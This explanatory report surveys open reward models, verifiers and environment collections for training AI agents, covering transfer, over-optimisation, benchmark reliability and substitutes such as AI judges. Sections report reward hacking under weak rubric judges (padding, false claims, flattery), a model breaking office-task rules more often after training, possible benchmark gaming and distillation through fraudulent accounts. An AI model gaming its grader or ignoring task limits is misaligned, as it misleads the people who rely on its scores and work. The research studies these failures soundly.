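The choice of open tasks mattered a great deal. When Together AI trained on two other public collections, SWE-Smith and SWE-Gym, the model improved little, often because every attempt at a task failed. Each training step also started 512 containers at once to run the tests. This eventually crashed the software managing them, and the team had to move to a cluster that could grow beyond 1,000 processor cores. DeepSWE's code, data and logs are public, so other teams can avoid some of this trouble, but they still need the hardware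 to run the training.

The range of graders used to train general-purpose open models has grown much wider. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports reinforcement learning on two mathematics datasets and on prompts with checkable constraints. When the 13-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 was weaker at mathematics than an earlier development version, the team trained it further on GSM8K and then on MATH. Eleven months later, *Olmo 3* (2025) extended checkable rewards to general subjects, partly by using other groups' open datasets, including coding data from NVIDIA.

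*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes NVIDIA's first training run on all its environments at once, followed by training on human feedback. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) combines the two kinds of training, sending each environment's answers to that environment's own verifier or reward model. This is much like RLAR's arrangement, except that NVIDIA's engineers decide in advance which grader goes with which task. In *INTELLECT-3* (2025), the company Prime Intellect also describes training on environments built with its own software library.

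Most of these developers built the main parts of their grading systems themselves, and several then published them. DeepSWE and Olmo 3 are clearer examples of one team training on another's published work, though two members of the DeepSWE team had helped develop R2E-Gym. Teams therefore often produced open graders while training their own open agents, before those graders helped others do the same. Open graders can still do harm, because a team that starts now can use what the earlier teams had to build.

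These projects changed their models, data and methods together, so the final scores don't isolate the graders' contribution. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) gives more direct evidence, reporting that training on all of NVIDIA's environments at once gave stable gains, while training on a single one severely damaged performance on other benchmarks. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, the full run used 21 environment configurations in mathematics, code, tool use and conversation, and generated 1.2 million attempts. For a developer training this way, an extra grader is valuable partly because it protects abilities that training with the other graders would otherwise erode.

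### Public collections of environments

A team that wants this breadth no longer has to build it all. NVIDIA has published NeMo Gym, the framework it used for Nemotron 3, along with a collection of environments. Each environment runs as a separate service, so a trainer can keep the policy on GPUs and run the simulated tasks on CPUs. The collection is growing beyond mathematics and code. For Nemotron 3.5, NVIDIA added a finance environment for agents, with questions based on large American companies' SEC filings. The environment's code is in the public NeMo Gym repository.

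Prime Intellect runs the Environments Hub, which *Endless Terminals* (2026) describes as a community site for finding and sharing environments. Environments built with Prime Intellect's library are Python packages that include their graders and that anyone can install. The company compares them to datasets because people can develop and test them separately from the training software. Someone who wants to train on ten kinds of task can therefore install a package for each instead of writing the graders.

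The number of environments in a collection is a poor measure of its breadth. *RLVE* (2025) offers 400 environments that programs can check, but multiplication and division count as two of them, and others cover sorting and finding the shortest path. The DeepSWE team treated 4,500 software tasks as a single environment. For training a general agent, it matters more whether a collection includes different kinds of work and whether learning one kind helps with another.

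### Coverage and transfer

Many narrow graders could help train a general agent in two ways. They might cover so many kinds of work that the agent practises nearly everything it will have to do, or training on a few kinds might teach skills that transfer to the rest. A rule that kept the graders for one kind of work closed would leave a gap in what open agents can do if they need that coverage, though training with the remaining open graders would partly fill the gap if skills transfer well.

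Rising scores during training on many environments are mostly evidence that the environments cover the abilities being tested. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) shows scores rising steadily together on a wide range of agent and reasoning benchmarks, but the run was optimising several of the abilities those benchmarks test. Evidence of transfer has to come from tasks unlike those in the training set.

Mehta and Chen (2026), in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super*, provide some of the best evidence. They trained NVIDIA's open model on five datasets separately, starting from the original model each time, and compared each trained version with the original. The table shows some of their results as changes in percentage points.

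| Training tasks | Test | Change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software changes | SWE-bench Pro V2 | +5.2 | +3.3 to +7.1 |
| Software changes | SWE-bench Verified, with the same agent software | −0.5 | −2.7 to +1.8 |
| Software changes | Terminal-Bench 2.1, with agent software used in training | +6.3 | +2.4 to +10.6 |
| Software changes | Terminal-Bench 2.1, with different agent software | +1.6 | −2.2 to +5.4 |
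| Reading charts with tools | Chartography, with tools | +11.2 | +7.5 to +15.0 |
| Reading charts with tools | Chartography, without tools | +0.2 | −2.6 to +2.8 |
| Single requests with many constraints | MultiChallenge, a test of longer conversations | +8.3 | +5.5 to +11.2 |
| Questions about PDF documents | AutomationBench, a test of office tasks done through software tools | +8.0 | +5.2 to +11.0 |

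Transfer was uneven and hard to predict. Training on software tasks improved results on one software repair benchmark but not another, and changing the agent software removed most of the gain on Terminal-Bench. Yet training on PDF questions, which involved no office software, raised scores on office work by 8.0 points, compared with 12.7 points from training on simulated office tasks.

The changes in behaviour help explain the pattern. After training on charts, the model measured marks in the image with code instead of judging by eye, so it gained almost nothing when it had no tools. After training on documents, it read the spreadsheets in the office tasks more often. But the same training raised the share of office tasks in which it broke at least one rule from 34.7% to 40.0%, whereas training on simulated office work, where the model lost its reward if it made forbidden changes, lowered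 that share from 37.3% to 32.5%. An agent may therefore learn useful habits from graders for other work without learning the limits that apply to its new job.

Both researchers work at Surge AI, which built the five datasets, so the company had an interest in showing that its data helps. The closed model GPT-6.1 Sol graded four of the five training runs, and hidden test suites graded the fifth. These results show what models can learn from graders, but not that they would learn it equally well from open ones.

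Training with a simple success check can also improve a model's performance on very different tasks. *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (Si, Bi and colleagues, 2026) trained an open model with 4 billion parameters to control simulated robots by writing short programs. The model practised on only 45 task instances from nine tabletop tasks, and its only reward was based on whether the simulator recorded a success. On 655 instances from tasks outside the training set, its success rate rose from 18.8% to 44.1%, while a 27-billion-parameter model from the same family scored 29.2% without this training. On a set of two-armed robot tasks in a different simulator, the smaller model's success rate rose from 14.0% to 52.4%. Training took about twelve hours on eight GPUs.

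Before training, the model typically wrote nine blocks of code at a time, which committed it to a series of actions before it had the result of the first. After training, it wrote one block at a time and used the result to choose the next step. The larger model already worked this way, so training partly corrected a weakness of the smaller one. Si and colleagues don't claim that the model learned to handle objects better, because the same ready-made components still carried out the grasps and movements.

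In both studies, much of what transferred was a way of working, such as gathering information before acting or checking the result of each step. Similarly, in the earlier experiments on agents with limited turns, training improved recovery from mistakes much more than it improved individual moves. These habits are useful in almost any long task, so a grader with a narrow subject can help train a general agent. Specialised knowledge seems to transfer less. After training, a search agent in another earlier experiment solved more questions that needed searching, but no more mathematics problems.

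*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an open training system for agents that use a command line, a graphical screen, a code repository or software functions. The same software supports all four settings, but the researchers trained a separate model for each rather than one general agent. They did not test whether practice in one setting improved an agent in another.

Their step-scoring method does show how easily a grader can move between settings. An ordinary open language model reads each action and the environment's response, such as an error message, a changed screen or a reply from the user, and votes on whether the action helped. Wang and colleagues added the average vote to the reward for the final outcome. In the function-calling tasks, the final score was 0.25, compared with 0.19 when they rewarded the outcome alone. In the graphical-screen tasks, it rose from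 0.31 to 0.33, but they tested the agent on the tasks it was trained on, so we can't tell from this result whether the skill carried over to new ones.

### Graders for AI research

Research on AI itself would be the most consequential subject for a grader, but it is expensive to grade. If a model proposes a change to how another language model is trained, the obvious check is to train a model with that change and see whether it predicts text better. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that each check takes 45 GPU-hours for a model with 486 million parameters. A typical reinforcement-learning run with 100 updates, 32 starting points per update and 8 proposals per starting point would need 25,600 checks, which would take 1.15 million GPU-hours and cost more than $16 million.

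The researchers replaced most of the checks with predictions. OpenAI's closed model GPT-6 Sol read the records of 100 real experiments and predicted how much each new proposal would help. Its predictions became the reward for training a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters. Three times during the run, the researchers carried out some of the proposals with the highest predicted benefit and added the real results to the records. The main run used 200 real experiments in total. Another closed model, GPT-6 Astra, turned the proposals into working code.

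The researchers then trained models to test the proposals on ten tasks that they had kept out of the training set. For ordinary language models, which write one token after another, the trained Qwen model's proposals reduced the prediction error by an average of 0.017 bits per byte of text. Proposals from GPT-6 Sol, which could consult 300 experimental records, reduced it by 0.006, and those from the untrained Qwen model increased it by 0.008. The trained Qwen model also did better on a model family that the researchers had left out of both the training and the records, where its proposals reduced the error by 0.054, compared with 0.022 for GPT-6 Sol's.

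The averages overstate the result somewhat. The trained Qwen model beat GPT-6 Sol with its records in only 51.7% of individual situations on the ordinary language models, so its lead came from a few large successes. It also made harmful proposals more often, in 39.2% of cases against 29.6%. It was learning to choose single changes to the pretraining of fairly small models, which is useful but far from all of AI research.

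The predictions stayed useful only while the predictor was regularly updated with results from real experiments. Without updates, its accuracy at picking the better of two proposals fell from 72% early in training to 37%, which is worse than chance. With them, accuracy was still 61% at the same point. The predictor without updates had overrated one change to the training of a small model called NanoChat, so the policy proposed changes of that kind more and more often.

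The predictor was an unmodified general model with a list of experimental results in its prompt. The scarce ingredient is therefore the list, rather than a grader that someone could download, and someone has to pay for the experiments on it. A rule that restricted only reward models and verifiers would not apply to a published table of such results, even though the table could help turn any capable language model into a grader for AI research.

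### Work that open graders leave out

Some important kinds of work, such as work whose quality is a matter of opinion, still have no direct grader, open or closed. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes a shift towards AI judges with weighted rubrics in fields that have no agreed right answer. These judges make training possible, but the policy learns to satisfy whoever wrote the rubric, and other competent people may want something different.

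Work that depends on how people react is also hard to grade, because real people are slow and few will take part in thousands of trials. Wang and colleagues instead used a language model to play a student, a teaching assistant and a teacher. They counted the student as satisfied when a response avoided signs of AI writing, such as bold text and numbered lists, and the teacher as satisfied when comments contained warm phrases such as "well done!" An agent can learn these preferences in a few sessions, but they are much simpler than what a negotiator or a manager has to learn about the people they deal with.

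Simulators can supply millions of attempts at physical tasks, but they leave out much of what goes wrong in a real kitchen or workshop. Si and colleagues have tested their system only in simulation, not on physical robots.

The largest gap is in work whose results take months or years to appear. NVIDIA's finance environment can check an answer about a company's accounts, but whether it was wise to invest in the company may not be clear for a decade. Lin and colleagues predicted results, but this requires some real results to start from, and theirs came from 100 experiments that each took hours. Grading year-long research plans this way would first require the records of a hundred finished projects, and more records each time the policy's plans became unlike any already recorded.

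## Where open graders fail as a training signal

A grader that accurately scores a policy's answers before training can become inaccurate as training changes those answers. Training makes high-scoring answers more common, including those the grader overrates. If this goes on long enough, the score keeps rising while the true quality of the answers peaks and then falls. Researchers call this over-optimisation, and it is the main reason an open grader may help other developers less than its published accuracy suggests.

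### Over-optimisation

Part of the problem is that selecting high-scoring answers favors those whose scores are too high by chance. Suppose a reward model's score is an answer's true quality plus a random error, and the two vary equally among the policy's answers. An answer that scores 2 points above average is then only about 1 point better than average, with error accounting for the rest. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) derive this result in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* and note that it can't explain a fall in quality. With random errors like these, quality keeps rising, but more slowly than the score. A fall requires a different kind of error, such as one that grows as answers become more unusual.

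Measuring the fall with human judges would have cost too much, so the three OpenAI researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models on most of these labels. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and tracked the gold model's score. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy, the gold score followed these curves for best-of-n and reinforcement learning:

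$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the early gain and $\beta$ sets how strongly the proxy's errors reduce that gain. Both can depend on the proxy's size and the amount of its training data.

Suppose $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.25 for best-of-n. The gold score rises to 0.75 at $d = 1$, peaks at 1 at $d = 2$, and falls back to 0 at $d = 4$. By the usual formula for the divergence of best-of-n, reaching the peak takes about 148 answers per prompt, and erasing the whole gain takes about 24 million. Best-of-n therefore rarely does much damage in practice. Reinforcement learning can move the policy much further, because each update starts from the policy the last one produced.

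Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it still held at 60,000. Larger proxies and more preference data gave better gold scores, while proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger policy gained less from the same proxy, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early.

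These experiments used models from the GPT-3 generation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same pattern in methods that train a policy directly on preference pairs, and fitted the reinforcement-learning curve to them. Developers therefore don't avoid over-optimisation by doing without a reward model.

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of the amount of preference data. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose that the best achievable gain grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, their rule explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold score, compared with 99.0% for a plain logarithm and 57.1% for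 a straight line.

If the rule holds, extra data soon adds little. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons by about 40%, and going on to 26 million, the number used for Skywork-Reward-V2, raises it by another 16%. This fits the earlier finding that about 290,000 well-chosen pairs were enough to beat the previous best open reward model. Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-n and an idealised form of reinforcement learning, but did not train a policy.

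Under their theory, the policy should also be allowed to move further from its starting point when the reward model was trained on more comparisons. Someone who downloads only the weights may not know how many comparisons were used, and has no gold model to check against. The reward model's score keeps rising after quality has peaked, so finding the peak requires a second grader or people to check the answers.

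### Choosing a reward model from a ranking

Most people who download a reward model have to rely on benchmark scores. The first widely used benchmark, RewardBench, measured how often a reward model preferred the better of two answers. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results in training.

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tried to build a better guide with *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark of 1,865 prompts that test factuality, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, relevance and ties. About 70% of the prompts come from people's chats with AI systems and had not been published before. In most of the benchmark, the reward model must pick the one good answer out of four. The ties prompts, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", have several correct answers. The model should score each of these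 above every wrong answer, without strongly preferring one correct answer to another.

Reward models score about 20 points lower on the new benchmark than on the first. Some of this drop probably comes from the format. If a reward model scores the good answer above any single bad one 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, it scores the good answer above all three bad ones only 86% of the time.

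The new scores predict best-of-n results well. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose among 16 answers from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the average result of its chosen answers on seven tests was 0.87.

The results were different when the team used 17 of the reward models to train the same Tulu model by reinforcement learning, with PPO. The model's average over nine tests was 54.1 before training. Well-matched reward models raised it to around 60, whether their benchmark scores were near 50 or near 68. But some of the highest-ranked reward models often gave no improvement, because they had started from a different model than the policy or had been trained on a different set of prompts.

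This happened even with closely related models. Tulu 3 8B SFT and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct come from the same Llama base model and differ only in their later training, yet reward models made from Llama Instruct worked poorly on the Tulu policy. Malik and colleagues therefore conclude that a reward model should share the policy's lineage, meaning the sequence of trained models that the policy comes from.

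Other experiments suggest that this is a risk but does not always happen. In the earlier comparison with random rewards, training with a Skywork reward model tripled the chat score of a small Qwen2.5 base model, although Skywork builds its 8-billion-parameter reward models on models other than Qwen2.5. Using a reward model from the same family as the policy doesn't guarantee success either. In RLAR's tests, a Llama-based reward model made a Llama policy much worse.

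For developers who didn't train it, the top-ranked open reward model is therefore a reasonable choice for best-of-n but a risky one for reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues advise people to apply a good reward model's training recipe to their own starting model instead of using the released weights. That requires the preference data, which open-weight developers don't always publish.

### Doubts about the top scores

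The main 8-billion-parameter model of Skywork-Reward-V2 leads the RewardBench 2 ranking. In a July 2025 blog post, *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, Zhilin Wang pointed out that Skywork had not released its preference pairs and had no plans to. Reward-model benchmarks publish their questions along with the right choices, so a developer can train on them, deliberately or by accident. Outsiders can catch this if the training data is public. Wang argues that developers who publish only weights therefore face less risk when they game a benchmark, and that this puts more transparent developers at a disadvantage.

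Wang particularly doubted the scores of an experimental Skywork model. Skywork had trained it on 26 million curated preference pairs, plus pairs from the 14 million it had discarded, with the preferences in the discarded pairs reversed. The model ranked first on all seven benchmarks in Skywork's main comparison. Wang tested it on 154 knowledge questions from JudgeBench, where the answering model has to repeat its chosen letter five times, as in "KKKKK". He deleted this instruction and the repeated letters. This removed nothing needed to judge the answers, so a sound reward model should have scored about the same.

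| Skywork reward model (8 billion parameters) | Original questions | Without the repeated letters | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| V2, Llama, experimental | 80.5 | 66.9 | 13.6 |
| V2, Llama | 74.7 | 70.1 | 4.6 |
| V2, Qwen3 | 69.5 | 63.6 | 5.9 |
| First series, Llama, v0.1 | 58.5 | 53.0 | 5.5 |
| First series, Llama, v0.2 | 59.7 | 53.9 | 5.8 |

The experimental model lost about 21 questions, compared with 7 to 9 for the others, and scored below the version trained on less data. This is good evidence that the model had learned something about the benchmark's format, but it doesn't show how the model learned it. Wang calls gaming possible but not certain.

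The published paper by Liu and colleagues answers some of Wang's criticism. He complained that Skywork hadn't tested whether its reward models help in training, but the current version lists downstream RLHF and human evaluation among its additional experiments. It also calls the suspect model "an experimental release". But the paper claims that its reward models beat leading language models by a wide margin on JudgeBench's knowledge questions. The best of those language models, OpenAI's o3-mini, scored 67.5 on the original questions. The experimental model no longer beats that score on Wang's edited questions, although he did not retest o3-mini.

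The main Llama model fared better, with the smallest drop of the five. RewardBench 2 also has mostly new prompts and came out only a month before Skywork's paper, so contamination is unlikely to explain the model's first place there.

### Weak judges and incomplete rubrics

AI judges with rubrics can fail because the judge misapplies the rubric or because the rubric leaves out something important. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separate these two failures in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen chat model on medical and scientific questions, once with GPT-4o mini as the judge and once with the stronger gpt-oss-120b. A panel of three frontier models that took no part in training then marked the answers against the same rubrics.

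| Measure | GPT-4o mini as judge | gpt-oss-120b as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training, medical | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Agreement with the panel before training, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| Newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejected, medical | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejected, science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |
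| Best score on HealthBench, a medical test with doctors' rubrics | 0.293, at step 200 | 0.316, at the last checkpoint |

With the weak judge, real improvement on HealthBench stopped at step 200, and by step 450 the policy had lost a quarter of its gain. The training score didn't show this decline and was still at or near its highest point when training ended. Most of the weak judge's mistakes were giving full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, crediting claims that the answer only implied, or accepting something on the right topic that didn't make the required point. The stronger judge made the same kinds of mistakes about a seventh as often.

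Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to detect the peak without a panel. They show the policy the rubric, have it write answers, and then calculate the probability it assigns to those answers without the rubric. As training works, the gap between how the policy writes with and without the rubric narrows, because it increasingly writes as if it had been shown the rubric. In all four main runs, this gap was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. A trainer with a cheap judge could therefore use the gap to stop near the peak, though this would not raise the peak.

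A stronger judge did not fix the rubrics. In the medical run with gpt-oss-120b, the panel preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answer on 78.4% when it did not. Completeness improved by 1.07 points on a seven-point scale, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

This may be because about 90% of the rubrics' weight was for things an answer should contain, and less than 9% was for checking that claims were true or that faults were absent. Suppose an answer earns half of each kind of mark under a 90/10 split, for a score of 0.50. A longer answer that earns 70% of the marks for content and none for avoiding faults scores 0.63. Even a judge that applied the rubric perfectly would give the longer answer a higher score. Listing the facts an answer should mention is also much easier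 than listing all the ways it could mislead.

Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test this explanation by changing the weights, and they trained each configuration only once. Given their results, a rising HealthBench score doesn't guarantee better answers overall, because HealthBench also gives about three-quarters of its weight to content.

Openness did not cause either failure. Anyone can download the better judge, gpt-oss-120b, which agreed with the panel almost as often as OpenAI's closed GPT-5 did. Outside developers can therefore get a good judge for free, but they still need a good rubric for each kind of task.

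### Errors in code verifiers

Code verifiers avoid some of these problems because they apply the same exact rule every time, but the rule can be wrong. A script that checks mathematical answers may reject a correct one written in a form it can't read, so developers sometimes add a language model to make the check more flexible. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) used GPT-4o to re-mark answers to 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint of training runs that used verifiers. When the verifier was a model, the training reward diverged from GPT-4o's marks, which fell steeply towards the end. In further tests, simple patterns in an answer could badly mislead both general language models and models trained specifically to verify answers.

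Software test suites also contain errors. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of the 138 had flawed tests that reject correct fixes. That is about 82 problems, or at least 16% of the full benchmark. OpenAI also audited SWE-bench Pro in 2026 and estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken.

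In the date-library example, a flawed test might demand an error message in exact words that the bug report never mentions. Correct repairs would then fail, and if every attempt in a group scored zero, the policy would learn nothing from them. If one attempt happened to use the right words, training would reinforce the lucky guess. Rejecting good work mostly wastes computation, but a test that accepts bad work teaches the policy to produce more of it. Both audits concern benchmarks, but public training collections often use the same kind of tests, which a project's developers wrote to check their own fix rather than every correct one.

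### Weaker agents or worse conduct

These failures weaken the leak argument, more for beginners than for experienced teams. A beginner who downloads the top-ranked reward model and trains until the score stops rising may well end up with a worse policy. An experienced team can build a reward model from the same starting model as its policy, check progress with a second grader and stop when performance peaks. Even the weak judge in the medical experiment produced a real gain in the first 200 steps.

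A faulty grader might also produce an agent that is capable but behaves badly. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that training with rubrics can lead to flattery, self-praise and padding, while training with exact rules leads more to gaming the rules. The medical experiment fits this, since the policy learned to write fuller answers with more false claims. However, these are faults in single answers, and a chat model that pads its answers is much less worrying than an agent that ignores its limits.

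The Surge AI experiments described earlier are more relevant to the worry about agents. Training on questions about documents made a model better at office tasks but also more likely to break the rules of those tasks. The document grader may have worked as intended, since grading answers about documents doesn't involve checking for violations of office rules. That grader was a closed model, so the harm didn't depend on using an open one.

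A grader can improve an agent's skills in the areas it measures while conduct it doesn't measure gets worse, as happened with the office tasks. A grader's flaws may limit how much an agent learns, or they may only affect how it behaves, so someone deciding whether to release a grader shouldn't count its flaws as a safeguard.

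## What developers can use in place of an open grader

Publishing a grader helps other developers only to the extent that it beats what they would have used without it. This difference is the marginal contribution of the release. If $Q(g)$ is the quality of the best policy a developer can train with grader $g$ on a given budget, and $s$ is the best substitute within reach, then

$$\text{marginal contribution of } g = \max\big(0,\; Q(g) - Q(s)\big)$$

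The maximum is there because a developer can ignore a grader that is worse than the substitute. Suppose a policy scores 30 on a test before training, 45 after training with a newly published reward model, and 43 after training with a general model prompted as a judge. The reward model raises the score by 15 points, but its release adds only 2 points over what the developer could already get. If the two graders produce equally good policies, the release may still save money or time.

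A release's marginal contribution depends on the developer and on what is already public. A company with its own annotators has better substitutes than a student does. If two equally good reward models are available, the developer in the example loses 2 points only if both are removed. Each release can therefore have a marginal contribution of zero even though the whole collection has a larger one.

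For some tasks, a substitute is already a better choice than an open grader. In the RLAR experiments, training with GPT-5 as the judge produced higher average scores than training with any single open grader, and a language model wrote the checking scripts that RLAR needed. Random rewards are free, but they worked only for certain models and barely worked on open-ended requests.

### A general model as the judge

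The most flexible substitute is a general language model with a grading prompt. It needs no training, though a person or a model has to write the rubrics. When grading medical and scientific answers, the open-weight gpt-oss-120b agreed with a panel of frontier models about 92% of the time.

It also takes little compute to run, because it uses only about 5 billion of its 117 billion parameters for each token. If the question, rubric, answer and verdict total 2,000 tokens, one call needs about 20 trillion operations, not much more than an 8-billion-parameter reward model needs for a 1,000-token answer. NVIDIA's H100, a common data-centre chip, can do roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, so a million calls would take one chip about 14 hours. The true figure could be ten times higher, because a model uses the chip much less efficiently when writing verdicts than when reading. Even 140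 hours would be far less than the roughly 9,200 GPU-hours that Together AI spent training DeepSWE.

Developers can also pay to use a closed model as a grader through its API (the interface programs use to send it requests), although most leading companies forbid customers to train competing models on the outputs. In February 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, accused three Chinese companies of doing this through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), one of them, DeepSeek, was responsible for more than 150,000 exchanges, which targeted Claude's reasoning, answers that would satisfy censors on politically sensitive questions, and grading against rubrics, which "made Claude function as a reward model for reinforcement learning".

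The post doesn't say how many of the exchanges were grading or what DeepSeek did with the scores. It describes the evidence for the attribution, such as IP addresses and request metadata, but doesn't reproduce it. Anthropic also has a stake because it competes with DeepSeek and supports export controls on chips, which it says the case justifies.

Nathan Lambert replied in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that 150,000 samples barely amount to a substantial experiment. He considers it possible but "extremely unlikely" that the rubric grading was used in a live reinforcement-learning run, because the access was spread over so many accounts. He expects a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model and guesses that a small team was responsible.

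The arithmetic supports him on live training. The medical and scientific runs described earlier used 2,048 judge calls per update, so 150,000 calls would last for 73 updates even if every exchange had been grading. But a developer can also collect verdicts once and train a reward model on them. Skywork AI built a strong reward model from about 290,000 well-chosen pairs, roughly twice as many, so 150,000 exchanges isn't negligible for this purpose, though most of them may have had nothing to do with grading.

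Lambert points out that most of the computation in reinforcement learning goes into generating the policy's own answers, which another model's answers can't replace. A developer using any substitute for a grader, even an excellent judge, therefore still has to pay for a large training run.

CNN asked DeepSeek and the other two companies for comment, but its article includes no reply from any of them (Liu, 2026, *Are China’s ‘AI tigers’ cheating?*). China's Commerce Ministry responded in September to similar accusations from the American government. A spokesperson called them groundless and described distillation (training one model on another's outputs) as a common and neutral practice, according to a Global Times article (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The article's account of the ministry's statement doesn't mention grading.

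Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says that Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, used Claude to judge model outputs, to score and filter training data, and to grade another American model's answers to hacking challenges. It says Xiaomi used Claude to judge the quality of certain answers. The report also counts over 12.1 million DeepSeek exchanges in 14 days of July, but it describes these as extracting Claude's reasoning and forwarding customers' requests, so the figure doesn't show how much DeepSeek used Claude for grading.

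If these accounts are right, companies that publish strong open models still went to considerable trouble to have a closed model grade for them. They may have found open judges not good enough. Another explanation, from Lambert, is that an API gives extra computing power to companies that can't buy enough chips. Either way, the owner of a closed model can partly withdraw this substitute for an open grader, which nobody can do with a released open model such as gpt-oss-120b.

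### The policy's own answers as labels

A developer can also do without any outside judge. *TTRL* (test-time reinforcement learning, 2025) trains a model on the questions it will face, without their answers. The model answers each question many times, a program extracts the final answers, and the most common one becomes the label. Attempts that match the label get a reward of 1, and the rest get 0. GRPO already draws a group of answers to each question, so producing the labels takes almost no extra compute.

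The paper reports that the trained policy can do better than the majority vote it learned from, and that it comes close to a policy trained on the same questions with the correct answers. The second result makes sense because the vote and the answer key give identical rewards whenever the most common answer is right. To beat the vote, the policy has to improve on some questions in a way that changes the most common answer to other questions.

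The method rewards a wrong answer when the most common answer is wrong. Suppose the policy gives the right answer to a question 40% of the time, a popular wrong answer 45% of the time, and scattered other answers the rest of the time. A vote over many attempts will usually pick the popular wrong answer. With $\beta = 0.5$, the formula for the best policy multiplies the rewarded answer's probability by 7.39 before rescaling. The wrong answer rises from 45% to 86%, and the right one falls from 40% to 10%. With the correct label, the right answer would have risen to 83%. Using more attempts per question makes the problem worse, because the vote becomes more likely to pick the wrong answer.

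*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same cycle, in which a popular wrong answer gains votes from one round of training to the next. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that complex reasoning tasks are especially prone to it, since a model may be systematically biased towards one mistake. Later work has documented outright collapse. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that researchers still lacked a formal account of when the labels can be trusted. A developer without an answer key cannot easily notice the collapse, because the answers agree more as the policy gets worse.

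Several successors try to limit the damage. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) accepts a majority answer as a label only when agreement is strong, and adds negative labels that rule answers out. It also describes RESTRAIN, an earlier method that weights the candidate labels instead of picking one and penalises answers given with low confidence. *TTVS* (2026) keeps the plain vote and calls it robust, but that can be true only where the majority is usually right. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* checks the candidates with external tools before choosing a label. This is probably the most dependable remedy, but it requires a verifier again.

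Voting also requires answers that a program can compare. Two attempts at a maths problem can both end in 81, but two essays or two fixes to a large codebase will almost never be identical, so there is no majority answer.

*Absolute Zero* (2025) replaces the vote with a program that runs code. One model both invents tasks and solves them. It might write a short function that sorts a list and returns the third item, along with an input such as [9, 4, 7, 1]. Running the function gives 7, and the model has to predict this result without running the code. In other tasks, the model has to work out the input or the function instead. Running the code gives a correct label every time, even when most of the model's answers share a mistake that would have decided a vote.

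The paper lists its training data as "No data", while the rival models it compares against used between 2,000 and 484,000 curated problems. The label covers only this stage of training, which started from a pretrained Qwen2.5 base model. Still, the grader is a free Python interpreter that nobody could sensibly restrict. The method needs a GPU cluster and a subject in which running code can show whether an answer is correct. Running code can't show whether a medical explanation is clear or whether an agent should have asked before deleting a file.

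### A reward from two published checkpoints

Anyone who can download a trained model and the reference model it started from already has a grader. Dividing the trained model's probability for a response by the reference model's, then taking the logarithm and scaling it, recovers the score that training rewarded, apart from a constant for each prompt.

Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, apply this to agents. Process reward models for agents are particularly hard to build, because sampling many continuations is impractical when an action sends an email or deletes a file. Agents also face a complication that single answers don't. A website or a customer may respond in several ways to the same action, and then the ratio no longer equals the reward. Oh and colleagues prove that it equals something arguably more useful:

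$$A(s,a) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)}$$

Here $s$ is everything that has happened so far, $a$ is the next token, and $A$ is how much better the expected outcome is after $a$ than after the policy's average choice in that situation. This is called the progress advantage. If training raised a token's probability from 0.10 to 0.30, its progress advantage is $\beta \ln 3$, or +1.10$\beta$. If training lowered it from 0.20 to 0.05, the progress advantage is −1.39$\beta$. Averaging these values over the tokens in a step gives the step's score.

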